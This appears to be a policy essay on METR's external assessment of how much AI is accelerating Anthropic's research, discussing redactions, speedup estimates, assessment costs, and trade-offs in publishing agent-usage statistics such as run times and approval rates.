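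Anthropic gave METR access to information well beyond what a usage report contains. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, compute for each, and forecasts of a future model's results. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models.

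METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that this index had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

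METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, METR couldn't publicly describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing details about bottlenecks are a serious loss for forecasters, because METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year and outsiders have to take that finding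 largely on trust.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. A company can avoid that problem by agreeing on a list of measures at the start and letting the evaluator publish the reason for any omission.

Still, the assessment gave outsiders information that Anthropic's own publications hadn't. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. An outside forecaster who read only the public statement would have underestimated the chance that the speedup had reached a factor of two.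 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Giving outsiders access also helps expose weak internal evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of staff about their use of models provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A company's internal figures can be as unreliable as outside ones, and nobody can tell unless the company publishes its method.

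But such assessments are slow. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about 28 person-weeks. Repeating the exercise every quarter at five companies would take 560 person-weeks a year, or roughly a dozen full-time staff. It would still give only four readings a year from each company, which would make it difficult to detect the effect of a new default setting. The assessor's relationship with the company can also matter. METR disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

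In an Anthropic pilot, outside teams designed studies without seeing conversations, which takes fewer resources than giving them in-person access. If the company let a team ask the same questions about the same accounts every month, the answers would form a time series. Outsiders could then spend their limited in-person time checking definitions and classifiers, which they can't do from a monthly table.

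### Objections to disclosure

Publishing counts of turns and accounts would show rivals how fast a product is growing and which customers it is losing. That would hurt the company commercially, but forecasters don't need exact counts. A figure such as "more than a million turns" is enough to show that sampling noise is small.

Companies could also index a series by setting its first month to 100, which hides the actual values but keeps the growth rate. This works for the number of users, but less well for run times. A rise from 100 to 150 could mean 20 minutes becoming 30 or two hours becoming three, and only the second takes an agent past a two-hour safety limit. For shares, an index can also hide how much further they can grow. Run times and permission shares should stay in their original units, which Anthropic and OpenAI have already used in public.

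Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help others advance faster. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies should publish as much of the evidence behind risk assessments as possible, though she accepts that some redactions are needed to protect intellectual property. One of her arguments is that companies mostly learn about each other's work through public channels, since law and social norms make it difficult to share details privately. She wants them to copy one another's safety practices, but publishing would also spread tips for faster research, so her argument lends some support to Anthropic's concern.

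The competitive risk of a release depends on which details it contains. A competitor could learn very little about how to train a better model from a percentile of turn length, but it might learn where to invest from a monthly breakdown of which research tasks Anthropic's agents complete unattended. Companies could therefore omit the kind of research from their internal figures, or publish those figures later than customer figures.

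Delay has its own cost. If a quantity doubles every T months, a figure that is d months old is too low by a factor of

2^(d/T).

If a figure doubles every four months, a three-month delay in publishing makes it 1.7 times too low, and a year's delay makes it eight times too low. A forecaster can correct for steady growth but can't see a recent change in the growth rate. A three-month delay seems tolerable for internal use, but a year's delay would remove most of the figure's value as a warning.

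This release poses less privacy risk than publishing conversations, because each row covers thousands of accounts. The risk is greatest where one large customer makes up most of a row. Minimum group sizes and added noise can address that, though they also hide some rare uses.

Gaming is harder to prevent. If journalists follow the 99.9th percentile of run time, a company can raise it by letting agents wait longer for tools or by merging turns it used to count separately. Staff can also pad their own figures, as the token leaderboards showed. Publishing the change log and several measures together makes gaming harder, because padding a run doesn't help an agent complete an eight-hour job. A company that also controls the success classifier could still game the results, so an evaluator would need to check a sample of the labels.

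Companies that want investors and customers also have a reason to show growth. *Enterprise signals* is partly a sales document: it describes how far typical firms lag behind, explains how to catch up, and offers OpenAI's enterprise customers a custom benchmark. Its data can be accurate and still give a one-sided picture, because OpenAI chooses the measures. A company with safety thresholds may have a reason to understate how much AI speeds up its own research, since reporting a large speed-up could bring stricter obligations. Publishing a fixed list of measures on fixed dates would make it harder to select data in either direction, and readers would notice a missing month.

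An independent body could hold the data and publish only industry totals. This would protect individual companies and still count customers who switch providers. But with only two contributors, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Even with five, a total that came mostly from one company would reveal that company's trend. An equally weighted average of the companies' growth rates would reveal less, but give a small product as much influence as a large one.

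Such a body could also collect data from customers. Jellyfish Research already does something close to this, combining Claude Code telemetry with GitHub signals in what it calls a proprietary dataset. Firms that use several coding agents could contribute all their logs, so one analyst could apply the same definition of a turn to every product. This approach wouldn't need permission from any AI company, but the sample would lean towards firms that buy analytics software and would miss individuals.

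METR lists several of the likely contributors (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) as past partners in pilot risk assessments. All five have also given METR access and tokens, so some people would want a statistical agency to hold the data instead.

A government could also require companies to publish usage figures, such as how often people approve agents' actions, without dictating how companies supervise their agents. In its February study, Anthropic warned against requirements such as human approval of every action, which it thought would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful step, having Congress subpoena METR's full report. That could recover the redacted evidence from autumn 2026, but forecasters would also need figures for later months.
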